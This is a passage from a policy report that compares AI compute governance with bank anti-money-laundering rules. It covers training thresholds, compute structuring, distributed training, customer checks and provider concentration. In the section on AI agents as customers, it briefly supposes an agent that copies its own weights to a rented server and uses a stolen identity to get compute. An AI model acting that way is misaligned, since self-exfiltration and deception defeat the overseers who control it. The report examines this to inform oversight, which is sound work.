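The half-trained model, which has had about 5×10^25 FLOP of training, may also be useful in itself. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. At that rate, half the compute corresponds to a leading model from only five or six months earlier. This comparison probably overstates the unfinished model's abilities, because it has missed the later stages of training that make a model good at following instructions and solving problems. Still, stopping a run halfway achieves much less than half of what refusing it at the start would have achieved.

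The provider achieves even less if it acts a day after the run finishes, because the customer may already have copied the weights elsewhere. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fills 671 gigabytes, which a business connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about nine minutes. The provider can close the account and report the customer, but it cannot get the copies back. Unlike stolen money, model weights can be passed on without giving them up.

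The cut-off still matters for running the model on a large scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that even when a model's weights are public, serving it to many users takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. Running or changing a single copy takes far less hardware. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights. A late cut-off could therefore hinder a company that wants to sell a dangerous model to millions of users, or a criminal group that needs thousands of copies at once, but it would hardly affect someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question.

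A bank report that arrives three months late can still help the police find money, but a report on a training run has to arrive before the run ends, and preferably before it starts.

### What a threshold measures

The $10,000 threshold determines when a bank should report cash, but the amount has almost nothing to do with harm. A car dealer may honestly deposit $50,000, and a transfer of $600 may pay for a crime. McKenzie calls the report a "process tripwire", which ordinary people can easily avoid but which creates evidence against criminals who use cash. The reporting rule does not apply to cheques or card payments because they leave a paper trail anyway.

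Total FLOP is a better but still rough guide to what worries governments about AI. Developers have found that a model's average prediction error falls quite smoothly as they increase training compute along with data and model size. These regularities, known as scaling laws, let them estimate a model's general ability before training it. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic: early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But a model that gets a dangerous task nearly right may still fail to complete it.

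The article concludes that regulators should use a compute threshold as a filter to choose which models to examine more closely. That seems right, because a very large model may be harmless and a small specialised one may not be. Sastry and colleagues worry about models trained on biological data, which take little compute and might help someone design a pathogen. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph wants governments to issue tradable permits for large training runs, as they do for carbon emissions, but concedes that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different risks.

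A provider can at least calculate the number without much difficulty. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, uses the formula from the EU's guidelines,

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the top speed of each chip and *U* the share of that speed the run achieves on average. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can do 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent of top speed, the formula gives

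$$N \times L=\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15}\times0.4}=2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 69 million chip-hours. A customer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, the bill would come to $139 million.

The result changes with the hardware. The Nvidia B200 chips used for Thomson have a top speed of 2.25×10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them would finish the same run in under 13 days. A threshold in chip-hours would go out of date with every new generation of chips, which is one reason to use FLOP. The number of chip-hours also depends on the share of top speed that the customer's software achieves, here 40 percent, which is the one figure missing from the invoice. At 30 percent, the original run would take 93 million chip-hours.

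Deciding what to add up is a harder problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU also counts later training and the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Following the EU's method, the Thomson team counted a separate group of 32 chips used only to grade the model's answers during one kind of training. A provider applying this method would have to know which of a customer's jobs belong to the same model. A bank doesn't have this problem when it adds up a day's cash deposits.

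Thresholds can also apply to the speed of a cluster. US export rules use a threshold of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that can be summed over many chips. Unlike total FLOP, which measures the computing a customer has already done, speed measures how much it could do in a given time.

### Splitting cash and splitting a training run

Splitting a cash deposit takes only another trip to the bank, and the parts together are worth as much as the whole. McKenzie adds that splitting deposits to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even when the money is lawful.

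A developer could attempt the equivalent for a training run by moving the half-trained model from one provider to the next, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Moving the model carries little technical penalty, but the developer still needs all 69 million chip-hours. If it used five providers in turn, each would receive an order for about 14 million chip-hours, worth $28 million. A provider would notice an order of that size even if the law did not require a report, whereas a bank teller may not remember a deposit of $9,000.

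A developer can instead split training across several providers, but the sites then have to exchange updates over long distances. Much recent research has aimed to make these exchanges less frequent. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces the traffic between sites about 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse.

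The penalty grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six, though nobody has tested this. With eight providers, the developer in the example would need 1.5×10^26 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at one site. Each provider would supply about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26, and the total bill would rise from $139 million to $208 million. The extra $69 million would seriously deter a start-up but perhaps not a government.

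Later work suggests that the penalty may be smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes a version whose sites do not wait for each other, so a failure at one does not hold up the rest. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained in the standard way. In one test, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model with 12 billion weights, trained across four regions of the United States, matched the quality of training in a single data centre. The model was small by current standards and one company controlled all four sites, so the test is weak evidence about what an evader could do at 10^26 FLOP with chips rented from rival providers, but it shows the direction of progress.

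Honest developers also have reasons to spread training across several sites. Hardware fails constantly in very large clusters, and few places have enough electricity for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of cable. It found that the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres. The dedicated fibre-optic cables this design needs would be hard to install in secret. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI and Google have already trained leading models across several data centres.

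A law against compute structuring would therefore have to depend on the developer's intention, as the cash offence does, rather than treat splitting as suspicious in itself. This works imperfectly even for cash. McKenzie notes that ordinary business can look exactly like structuring, and that people who had never heard of the offence have suffered serious legal consequences.

Splitting a training run across providers doesn't change the legal obligations of a developer already subject to the EU or California thresholds, because those thresholds apply to a model's total compute wherever the training took place. But it does make the total harder for any one provider to see. The main danger is that a developer who reports nothing could go undetected, and finding such developers would require the kind of information sharing between providers that Egan and Heim proposed.

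Some training may involve no compute provider at all. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for runs in which volunteers contribute their own chips and nobody is in charge. No project has fully achieved this yet, though several start-ups are trying. A government that wanted to stop such a run would have no obvious company to contact. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. The compute used in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade because the organisers would struggle to find enough chips.

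Distributed training networks do not have to catch up with the largest companies to matter to regulators. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.4×10^18 operations per second. A training network of that speed could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader argument by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. The evidence supports this for small models but not yet for the largest. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods reduce communication between chips, while the amount of compute a good model needs stays the same or rises. The companies with the most chips can also use these methods.

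### How thresholds age

The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions took more than half a century to fall to about an eighth of its original value. As it lost value, banks had to report more and more ordinary transactions.

AI prices change much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year, about six times faster than the price of compute. At that rate, an eightfold change takes ten months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, at which an eightfold change would take 11 to 16 months.

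Both studies measured the price of running models. A training threshold depends instead on the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, and that amount has fallen more slowly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 16 over three years. If the trend has held since Order 14110 set its threshold in October 2023, a developer can now match a 10^26 FLOP model of that time with about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold.

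Meanwhile, the leading developers have continued to use more computing power. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run up to October 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. More and more customers therefore exceed a fixed threshold, as also happens with cash. But some models that would once have exceeded the threshold now fall below it, although they are just as capable, and this problem has no counterpart in banking. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of customers who exceed it, but even more of these capable models would then fall below it.

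Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. A review would first have to decide what the threshold is for, because Egan and Heim wanted a moving threshold to serve two purposes that require moving it in opposite directions. If a government wants to know who is training the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as those models grow. If it wants to find everyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and within a few years it would be checking a large number of ordinary companies.

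Developers are also changing what they use compute for. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares several sets of rules, including the EU's and the revoked American order, and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes any duty based on inference. This made sense when training largely determined what a model could do. Developers can now improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Two customers with the same model may get different abilities from it, depending on how much compute they use on each question.

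*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already takes about four times as much compute as training. The paper proposes estimating a model's abilities with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. That might work for comparing models in a laboratory, but a provider would find it hard to apply, because from the outside 10,000 chips working on one very hard problem look much like 10,000 chips answering a million easy questions.

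Training has come to resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes into the attempts. For INTELLECT-2, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained this way over the internet, generating attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. The attempts do not depend on each other, so they can run on scattered chips with slow connections. The EU's method includes this compute in the total, but a provider looking for one large, tightly linked cluster could miss it. This resemblance to inference also makes workload classification, which means judging from usage data what a customer is running, more difficult.

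Even FLOP is becoming less informative as a unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Inference often depends more on a chip's memory and its links to other chips than on how many operations it can do, and Epoch AI now uses an index that includes all three.

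In one respect, though, the shift to inference makes compute more like money. A training run ends once it produces its result, but an AI service has to rent chips for as long as it operates, so a provider can stop it at any time, much as a bank can freeze an account. A limit on compute per day or month, similar to the daily limit for cash, would make more sense for these services than a limit on the running total, which every successful service would eventually exceed.

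### Uranium instead of money

Sastry and colleagues instead compare data centres to uranium enrichment plants. An enrichment plant turns uranium into fuel or, if it runs for longer, into material for a bomb, and a data centre turns data into models that may be harmless or, with more training, dangerous. Both processes need expensive equipment and take time, and inspectors can measure how far they have gone. The match is not exact, since chips correspond to the centrifuges and data corresponds to the uranium.

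Enriched uranium is a closer comparison to computing power than money is in several respects. A country with more enriched uranium can make more bombs, and more training compute generally makes a more capable model, but a larger bank deposit is not in itself more dangerous. Nuclear inspectors also estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and a similar measure suits training runs. The 100,000 chips in the example would have a breakout time of 29 days to 10^26 FLOP. A regulator can use that figure to work out how often it has to check.

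Computing equipment is also physical, so governments can count it and track where it goes, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Chips should be partly easier to track, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports. But chips would be harder to track across borders, because they are not radioactive and guards cannot find them with a radiation detector.

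Sastry and colleagues partly credit the nuclear regime for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. This record is more encouraging than the one Nazzari and Reuter found in banking, although nobody knows what would have happened without the regime. The regime did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises.

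Computing power differs from both money and enriched uranium in that the model it produces can be copied. Knowing how to build a nuclear bomb has rarely been enough to get one, because the builder still needs enriched uranium, and a thief who steals a kilogram of it cannot copy it to make more. But someone with moderate skill in machine learning and a copy of a model's weights can avoid the entire cost of training. Counting chips carefully is of little use if the weights leak, so a compute regime also depends on how well developers and providers protect them.

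Compute is also more like money than uranium in how little an order reveals about the customer's purpose. Uranium has few uses, and highly enriched uranium has even fewer, while money and compute have countless legitimate ones. A provider can infer from an order for 100,000 chips that the customer is rich and probably working on AI, but, like a bank, it still has to find out who the customer is and what they plan to do.

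## Few large customers instead of millions of small ones

More than 100 million American households have a bank account, and banks have to identify every account holder. A list of the companies that have trained the largest AI models would fit on a single page. This difference affects what an identity check can achieve and how much time a provider or a government can spend on each customer.

### Counting the customers

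FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in the twelve months to September 2025. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers, including casinos and money services businesses, send reports to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. The different periods probably don't explain the whole gap. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of those reports.

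Spending 20 minutes on each of the 4.8 million reports would take 1.6 million hours a year, the work of about 800 full-time staff. In practice, the reports serve largely as a database, which police and other agencies searched more than 63 million times that year.

The numbers for AI are much smaller. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models were estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative.

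These counts are uncertain near the threshold. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded it, and where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list also omits any model that its developer kept secret, and a search for hidden training runs would be looking for those developers.

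The number of models will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A compute provider has to check developers, and there are fewer developers than models. The mid-2025 list has 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, the forecasts would imply 37 to 111 developers above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and about 73 above 10^26 in 2030. The ratio could easily change, since established developers keep releasing new models while cheaper training brings in newcomers. Some developers also own their chips and would not be anyone's customers. Still, a government would probably have to deal with dozens of companies, or at most a few hundred, for the rest of the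 decade.

### Large customers that are not AI laboratories

A provider that looked only at order size would find many other companies too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

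Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its median estimates for the five developers, updated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), total about 6.1 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were not yet running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the share rises to 51 percent. The five developers therefore likely used less than half of the running capacity, but this is not certain.

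The remaining compute probably goes to smaller language model developers, companies running models with public weights, and work on video, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online, also use a lot of it.

On the assumptions used earlier in this report, about 32,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, those outside the five leading developers would be enough for about 300 clusters of that size. This leaves room for many customers to use as much compute as a leading AI developer without training a leading model. The actual number of large customers could be very different from 300, because much of the hardware is in smaller clusters or belongs to the companies that use it.

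Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below their compute threshold or far above it. That may be true of training runs, but a video service that rents chips all year could gradually reach it too. The provider would then have to find out what the customer was doing, much as a bank has to find out why a car dealer deposits so much cash.

The leading developers may come to use a larger share of the world's AI compute. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent and increase their computing power a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. A threshold based on size would then select mostly AI developers, though providers would also depend more heavily on those two customers.

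### Hackers and model developers in the same rule

The draft rule of January 2024 covered two groups of customers with little in common. One group is the hackers whom Trump's 2021 order targeted. They rent small virtual servers to make their traffic seem to come from inside the United States, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, explains in *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*. They can also buy stolen login details, often for accounts their owners no longer use.

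Banking is a fair model for these customers because there are many accounts, each brings in little money, and the people who abuse them use false names. An investigator who finds an attacking server wants to know who rented it, just as one who finds a suspicious payment wants to know who owns the account. The Department of Commerce (2024) had this problem in mind when it decided not to exempt small providers, arguing that attackers could use even a small unregulated provider to reach the wider network.

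But a fair model can still be a bad policy. In December 2022 the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members come from industry, to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

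Experts who briefed the committee gave several reasons. The hackers who worry investigators most, such as those working for governments, are also the best at passing as Americans. A rule aimed at foreigners would give them more reason to pose as Americans, and the committee found no quick and accurate way to tell foreign and domestic customers apart. The rule would also increase demand for stolen identities and lead some attackers to move to providers abroad that do not cooperate with American investigators.

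The finding is based on little evidence. The committee relied on briefings, which were mixed, and some government officials thought the checks would make threats easier to monitor. It saw no rigorous study of the alternatives and could not obtain data for comparing banks with cloud providers. It also said that more analysis was needed to decide whether providers should file suspicious activity reports as banks do.

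More importantly for AI, the finding is about hackers. The committee finished its report on September 26, 2023, a month before President Biden's order added large training runs to the planned rule. It did not consider whether a provider should know who is renting 10,000 chips for three months, and most of its reasons do not apply to such a customer. The customer could not pay a $43 million bill with a stolen credit card, and could not get a model by abandoning the training run after a few hours. The worry about customers moving abroad does apply, because a large developer can look for chips in another country.

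Even so, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of web hosts and other internet companies, quoted the finding when it asked Commerce to withdraw the entire draft. The finding supports withdrawing the checks on small accounts, but it does not concern the reports on AI training. The software industry's trade association, SIIA (2024), made a better request when it asked Commerce to write separate rules for the two orders. SIIA noted that officials and companies had discussed the hacking rules for years, while the thinking about AI was much less developed.

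If a government checks small accounts, it should expect the worst customers to try to evade the checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists stolen payment details, shell companies and accounts bought from people who have already passed the checks. Identity checks can make these methods more expensive and leave investigators some evidence, but they won't keep out a determined attacker.

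### What one check costs

Commerce estimated that identifying and verifying a customer would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. It expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, so even the busiest provider would spend only $39,000 and about 330 hours a year.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered this estimate absurdly low. It cited a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, a company that sells software for such checks, in which a single review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At those prices, 1,000 reviews would cost a provider between $500,000 and $4.5 million. The two estimates are probably for different tasks. Most banks in the survey had teams of 500 to 3,000 people carrying out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, which suggests that they were investigating companies with complicated ownership. Checking a passport for an ordinary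 account should cost much less.

Whichever figure is right, its importance depends on the customer's size. The table compares a customer who pays an assumed $10 a month for a web server with the customer in the earlier example, who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days.

| Cost of one check | Share of a $120 yearly bill | Share of a $43 million bill |
|---|---:|---:|
| $39 (Commerce) | 33% | 0.0001% |
| $500 (banks, low end) | 417% | 0.001% |
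| $4,500 (banks, high end) | 3,750% | 0.01% |
| $117,000 (1,000 hours at Commerce's hourly cost) | 97,500% | 0.3% |

A web host could not afford to review each small customer as fully as a bank does. A compute provider could spend 1,000 hours reviewing a large customer at negligible cost to itself. If 111 developers exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2028, reviewing each of them this thoroughly would take 111,000 hours, or a year's work for about 56 full-time staff worldwide.

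SIIA estimated that the draft would cost providers $2.5 billion a year, while Commerce's highest estimate was $171.7 million. SIIA got its figure by applying the share of revenue that American banks spent on KYC checks in 2019, 5.2 percent, to the $48.6 billion revenue of the US cloud infrastructure industry. This assumes that a cloud provider has as many customers to check for each dollar of revenue as a bank does. That might be true of a company renting out cheap web servers, but one that rents thousands of chips to a few developers would have far fewer.

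Commerce made the opposite mistake with training runs. It allowed a provider 20 minutes to report one, the same time as for checking an ordinary account, although the report required much more information. Its budget for the government's side was more realistic, with two officials spending ten hours each on every notification. (For the 500 notifications it expected, this would cost about $1 million at the hourly rate it gives, not the $409,200 it states.)

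The time a review takes may be a bigger problem than its cost. A 210-day review that started on the same day as a 90-day training run would finish four months after the run ended. The provider would have to start the review during sales negotiations, while it still has time to refuse the customer.

### When everyone knows who the customer is

Identity checks are almost pointless for the leading AI laboratories, because their compute providers already know who they are. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Identity checks also don't give a government the information it wants, which is what Anthropic is training, how dangerous the model might be and whether thieves could steal the weights.

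Selling compute to a large customer is more like making a bank loan than opening a bank account. Before lending a well-known company $43 million, a bank mainly studies the company's plans and finances and spends little time confirming that it exists. The loan agreement usually requires the borrower to send regular financial statements and to ask the bank before making certain major changes. If the borrower breaks these terms, the bank can demand repayment.

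A compute contract could similarly require the customer to describe each large training run in advance, report any major change and allow an outside inspection of its security. The provider could suspend access if the customer refused. But SIIA points out that providers normally see only how much compute a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, so someone else would have to check compliance with many of these terms. There would also be too few past cases to show what a dangerous developer looks like.

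Identity checks remain useful for large customers that nobody recognises. If a company founded last year, with no published research and no obvious source of money, orders 10,000 chips, the provider should find out who is behind it. This is easier because there are few leading developers, so a government can keep a list of them and concentrate on everyone else. A bank regulator could not do the same, because it could never know most of a country's account holders by name.

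### Resellers

A reseller buys computing power from a provider and sells it to its own customers, so behind one large customer the provider knows, there may be hundreds it doesn't. If a reseller rents 30,000 chips, the provider cannot tell from the order whether 300 small companies will share them or one developer will use them all. A developer could also buy from several resellers so that no single order looked unusual.

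According to NSTAC, resellers account for a tiny percentage of sales, and foreign resellers for even less. But resellers often have weaker security than the provider. A reseller may manage accounts for dozens of customers, so an attacker who takes over one administrator's account may be able to use all of the customers' accounts.

A provider could ask resellers for the names of their final customers, but resellers have a commercial reason to refuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that customer lists are valuable, and that a reseller who shares one risks losing business to the company that owns the infrastructure. The Commerce Department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers keep that information private, so it assumed that about half of American providers had at least one.

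FUNNULL, a company based in the Philippines, rented internet addresses from large cloud companies. The security firm Silent Push, which had tracked malicious websites on FUNNULL's network since 2022, discovered the practice and called it "infrastructure laundering". In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred American companies from doing business with FUNNULL. Yet Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* reports that some companies did not immediately close its accounts. Publicly identifying the customer was not enough to make every provider cut it off promptly.

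FUNNULL rented internet addresses, which are much cheaper than AI chips. A reseller of AI chips would have fewer customers, and the largest would be easier to find. A government could require these resellers to name any customer who rents more than a set number of chips, and exempt smaller customers.

### Foreign parents and third countries

Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a Singapore subsidiary that rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre. The subsidiary may have a local address, directors and bank account. A provider that checks only where the customer is registered will miss the connection to China.

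Banks' experience is useful here because they routinely identify the owners behind companies. US export rules already require something similar of companies that sell advanced chips. CM Trade Law, a law firm's blog, describes official guidance from May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The blog advises exporters to investigate their customers' ultimate owners.

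The government has applied the same test to rented chips. BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, issued a chip export rule in January 2026 that required applicants for certain licences to list remote users with a parent company in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer also had to use KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster explain that it also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips or their use would be diverted.

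Tracing the parent company will not always reveal the real user. A Malaysian company with only Malaysian shareholders could rent chips and run a Chinese developer's training job on them for a fee. Its ownership records would accurately show no link to China. The provider would have to ask whom the work was for and follow up if the answer made little sense, such as when a small property company orders 10,000 chips. Banks face the same difficulty when someone opens an account in their own name to hold another person's money.

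### AI agents as customers

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a series of tasks on its own, such as comparing prices and paying for a service. If an agent rents a server for a company, the provider should treat the company as the customer, as a bank does when an employee opens an account for their employer. The agent has no passport or home address to check, so the provider needs to know who authorised it and who is responsible for what it does.

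Agents will make it harder to check small accounts. NSTAC heard that customers already sign up for cloud services much faster than for bank accounts. An agent could apply to hundreds of providers at once, while each provider's staff spent 20 minutes on the application. Forged documents and faces are also getting better. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about criminals using deepfakes (realistic AI-generated media) to defraud financial institutions.

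The hardest case would be an agent acting without any person's permission, such as one that had copied its own weights to a rented server. It could not truthfully name a customer, but it could give a stolen identity. Running one copy of a model also takes far less hardware than training one, so the agent would stay well below any threshold designed for training runs. A provider would be more likely to notice it through a strange payment or unusual network traffic than through an identity check.

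Renting enough chips for a large training run would be much harder for such an agent. It would need tens of millions of dollars and weeks of negotiation with a sales team, which could insist on meeting the people in charge.

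## Concentrated providers that are often their own customers

The United States has more than 4,000 banks and about as many credit unions, all with anti-money-laundering (AML) duties. They are among the roughly 335,000 filers that report to FinCEN. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A supervisor could get to know five companies well, but most of them also build AI models or own part of a company that does, which gives them reasons to be lenient with their customers and themselves.

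### How many providers there are

These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts firms and the other measures a share of capacity. A few very large banks hold much of the industry's assets, so counting banks makes the industry look less concentrated than it is. Epoch AI's estimate includes chips that the owners use themselves, so it does not show how concentrated the rental market is. Meta, for example, owns a lot of compute but is not a major cloud company.

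The number of providers also depends on what counts as a provider. When the Department of Commerce drafted its 2024 rule, it gave a low estimate of 25 firms, assuming that providers sold everything directly rather than through American resellers. For its high estimate, it added 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them did not resell computing infrastructure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that Commerce had picked the wrong industry. It preferred the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021.

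The coalition blamed the draft's definition for the confusion. A service counted if it offered processing, storage or networks on which customers could run software that was "not predefined", but Commerce never explained what "predefined" meant. The coalition argued that, on a broad reading, a company that hosts blogs would have to identify every blogger. It wanted Commerce to withdraw the draft, so it had an interest in making the scope look absurd. Still, a regulator cannot plan how to supervise firms without knowing whether it is responsible for 25 of them or 17,000.

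The table shows how much this matters, assuming an inspector works 2,000 hours a year and spends 100 of them on each firm.

| Firms to supervise | Number | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Core US infrastructure providers (Department of Commerce, low estimate) | 25 | about 1 |
| The same, plus all telecommunications resellers (Department of Commerce, high estimate) | 1,837 | 92 |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting (Internet Infrastructure Coalition) | 17,000 | 850 |
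| Institutions and other filers that report to FinCEN | 335,000 | 16,750 |

A hundred hours is far too little for Microsoft and too much for a small web host, so the totals are only illustrative. Commerce's estimate of the government's costs would pay for about two full-time employees to review providers' notifications, and it included nothing for inspecting providers.

Few of the 17,000 providers could supply thousands of connected AI chips to one customer, so a rule about large training runs could exempt nearly all of them. Heim and colleagues expect that there are far fewer providers able to serve leading developers than there are banks, though they don't give a number.

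### The other 29 percent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. That leaves about 24 percent for everyone else outside the five hyperscalers.

The five largest owners hold all but about 4.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips, so the remainder would be enough for about 150 such runs at once, if all of it were running and grouped into suitable clusters. Supervising only the five largest owners would therefore leave plenty of compute for a developer who wanted to avoid those owners.

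Some of this capacity belongs to specialist AI clouds, which rent out AI chips and offer less of the general-purpose computing that hyperscalers sell. The best known is CoreWeave, an American company with data centres in six countries. It had only 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, but its contracts are worth tens of billions of dollars, so it could afford a serious compliance department. A regulator could supervise the largest specialist clouds much as it would the hyperscalers.

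State-backed data centres are harder to supervise. Heim and colleagues mention India, Japan and the United Kingdom as countries that want more computing capacity of their own, and they worry that this could reduce interest in common international rules. When a government owns a provider, one of its departments has to police another. The government may also want the model that worries a foreign regulator.

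Rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners of idle chips rent them to strangers. The marketplace handles the payment but someone else owns the machine, so a law would have to specify whether the marketplace or the machine's owner must identify the customer. Because the machines are scattered, they are poorly suited to training a very large model and more useful for running or modifying a small one.

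Some companies own large clusters for their own use. xAI built its Colossus data centres to train its own models, and became a major provider when it signed its contract with Anthropic. A regulator that looked only at companies advertising chips for rent would have missed xAI until then. A better starting point would be a list of everyone who owns a large cluster. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, would have produced such a list, although Heim and colleagues note that its high threshold would have excluded some clusters capable of training leading models.

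### What concentration makes easier and harder

A customer whom one provider refuses can try another. Suppose *n* providers could serve a harmful customer, and each would wrongly accept it with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of them accepts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each provider makes this mistake 5 percent of the time, the customer has a 23 percent chance of success with five providers and a 72 percent chance with 25. With 1,800 providers, success is practically certain. The formula assumes the providers' mistakes are independent. If they all use the same checklist, a customer who can fool one can probably fool the rest, and having fewer providers helps much less.

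A shortage of chips makes it even harder to shop around. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). A developer that finds a willing provider might still have to wait months for chips.

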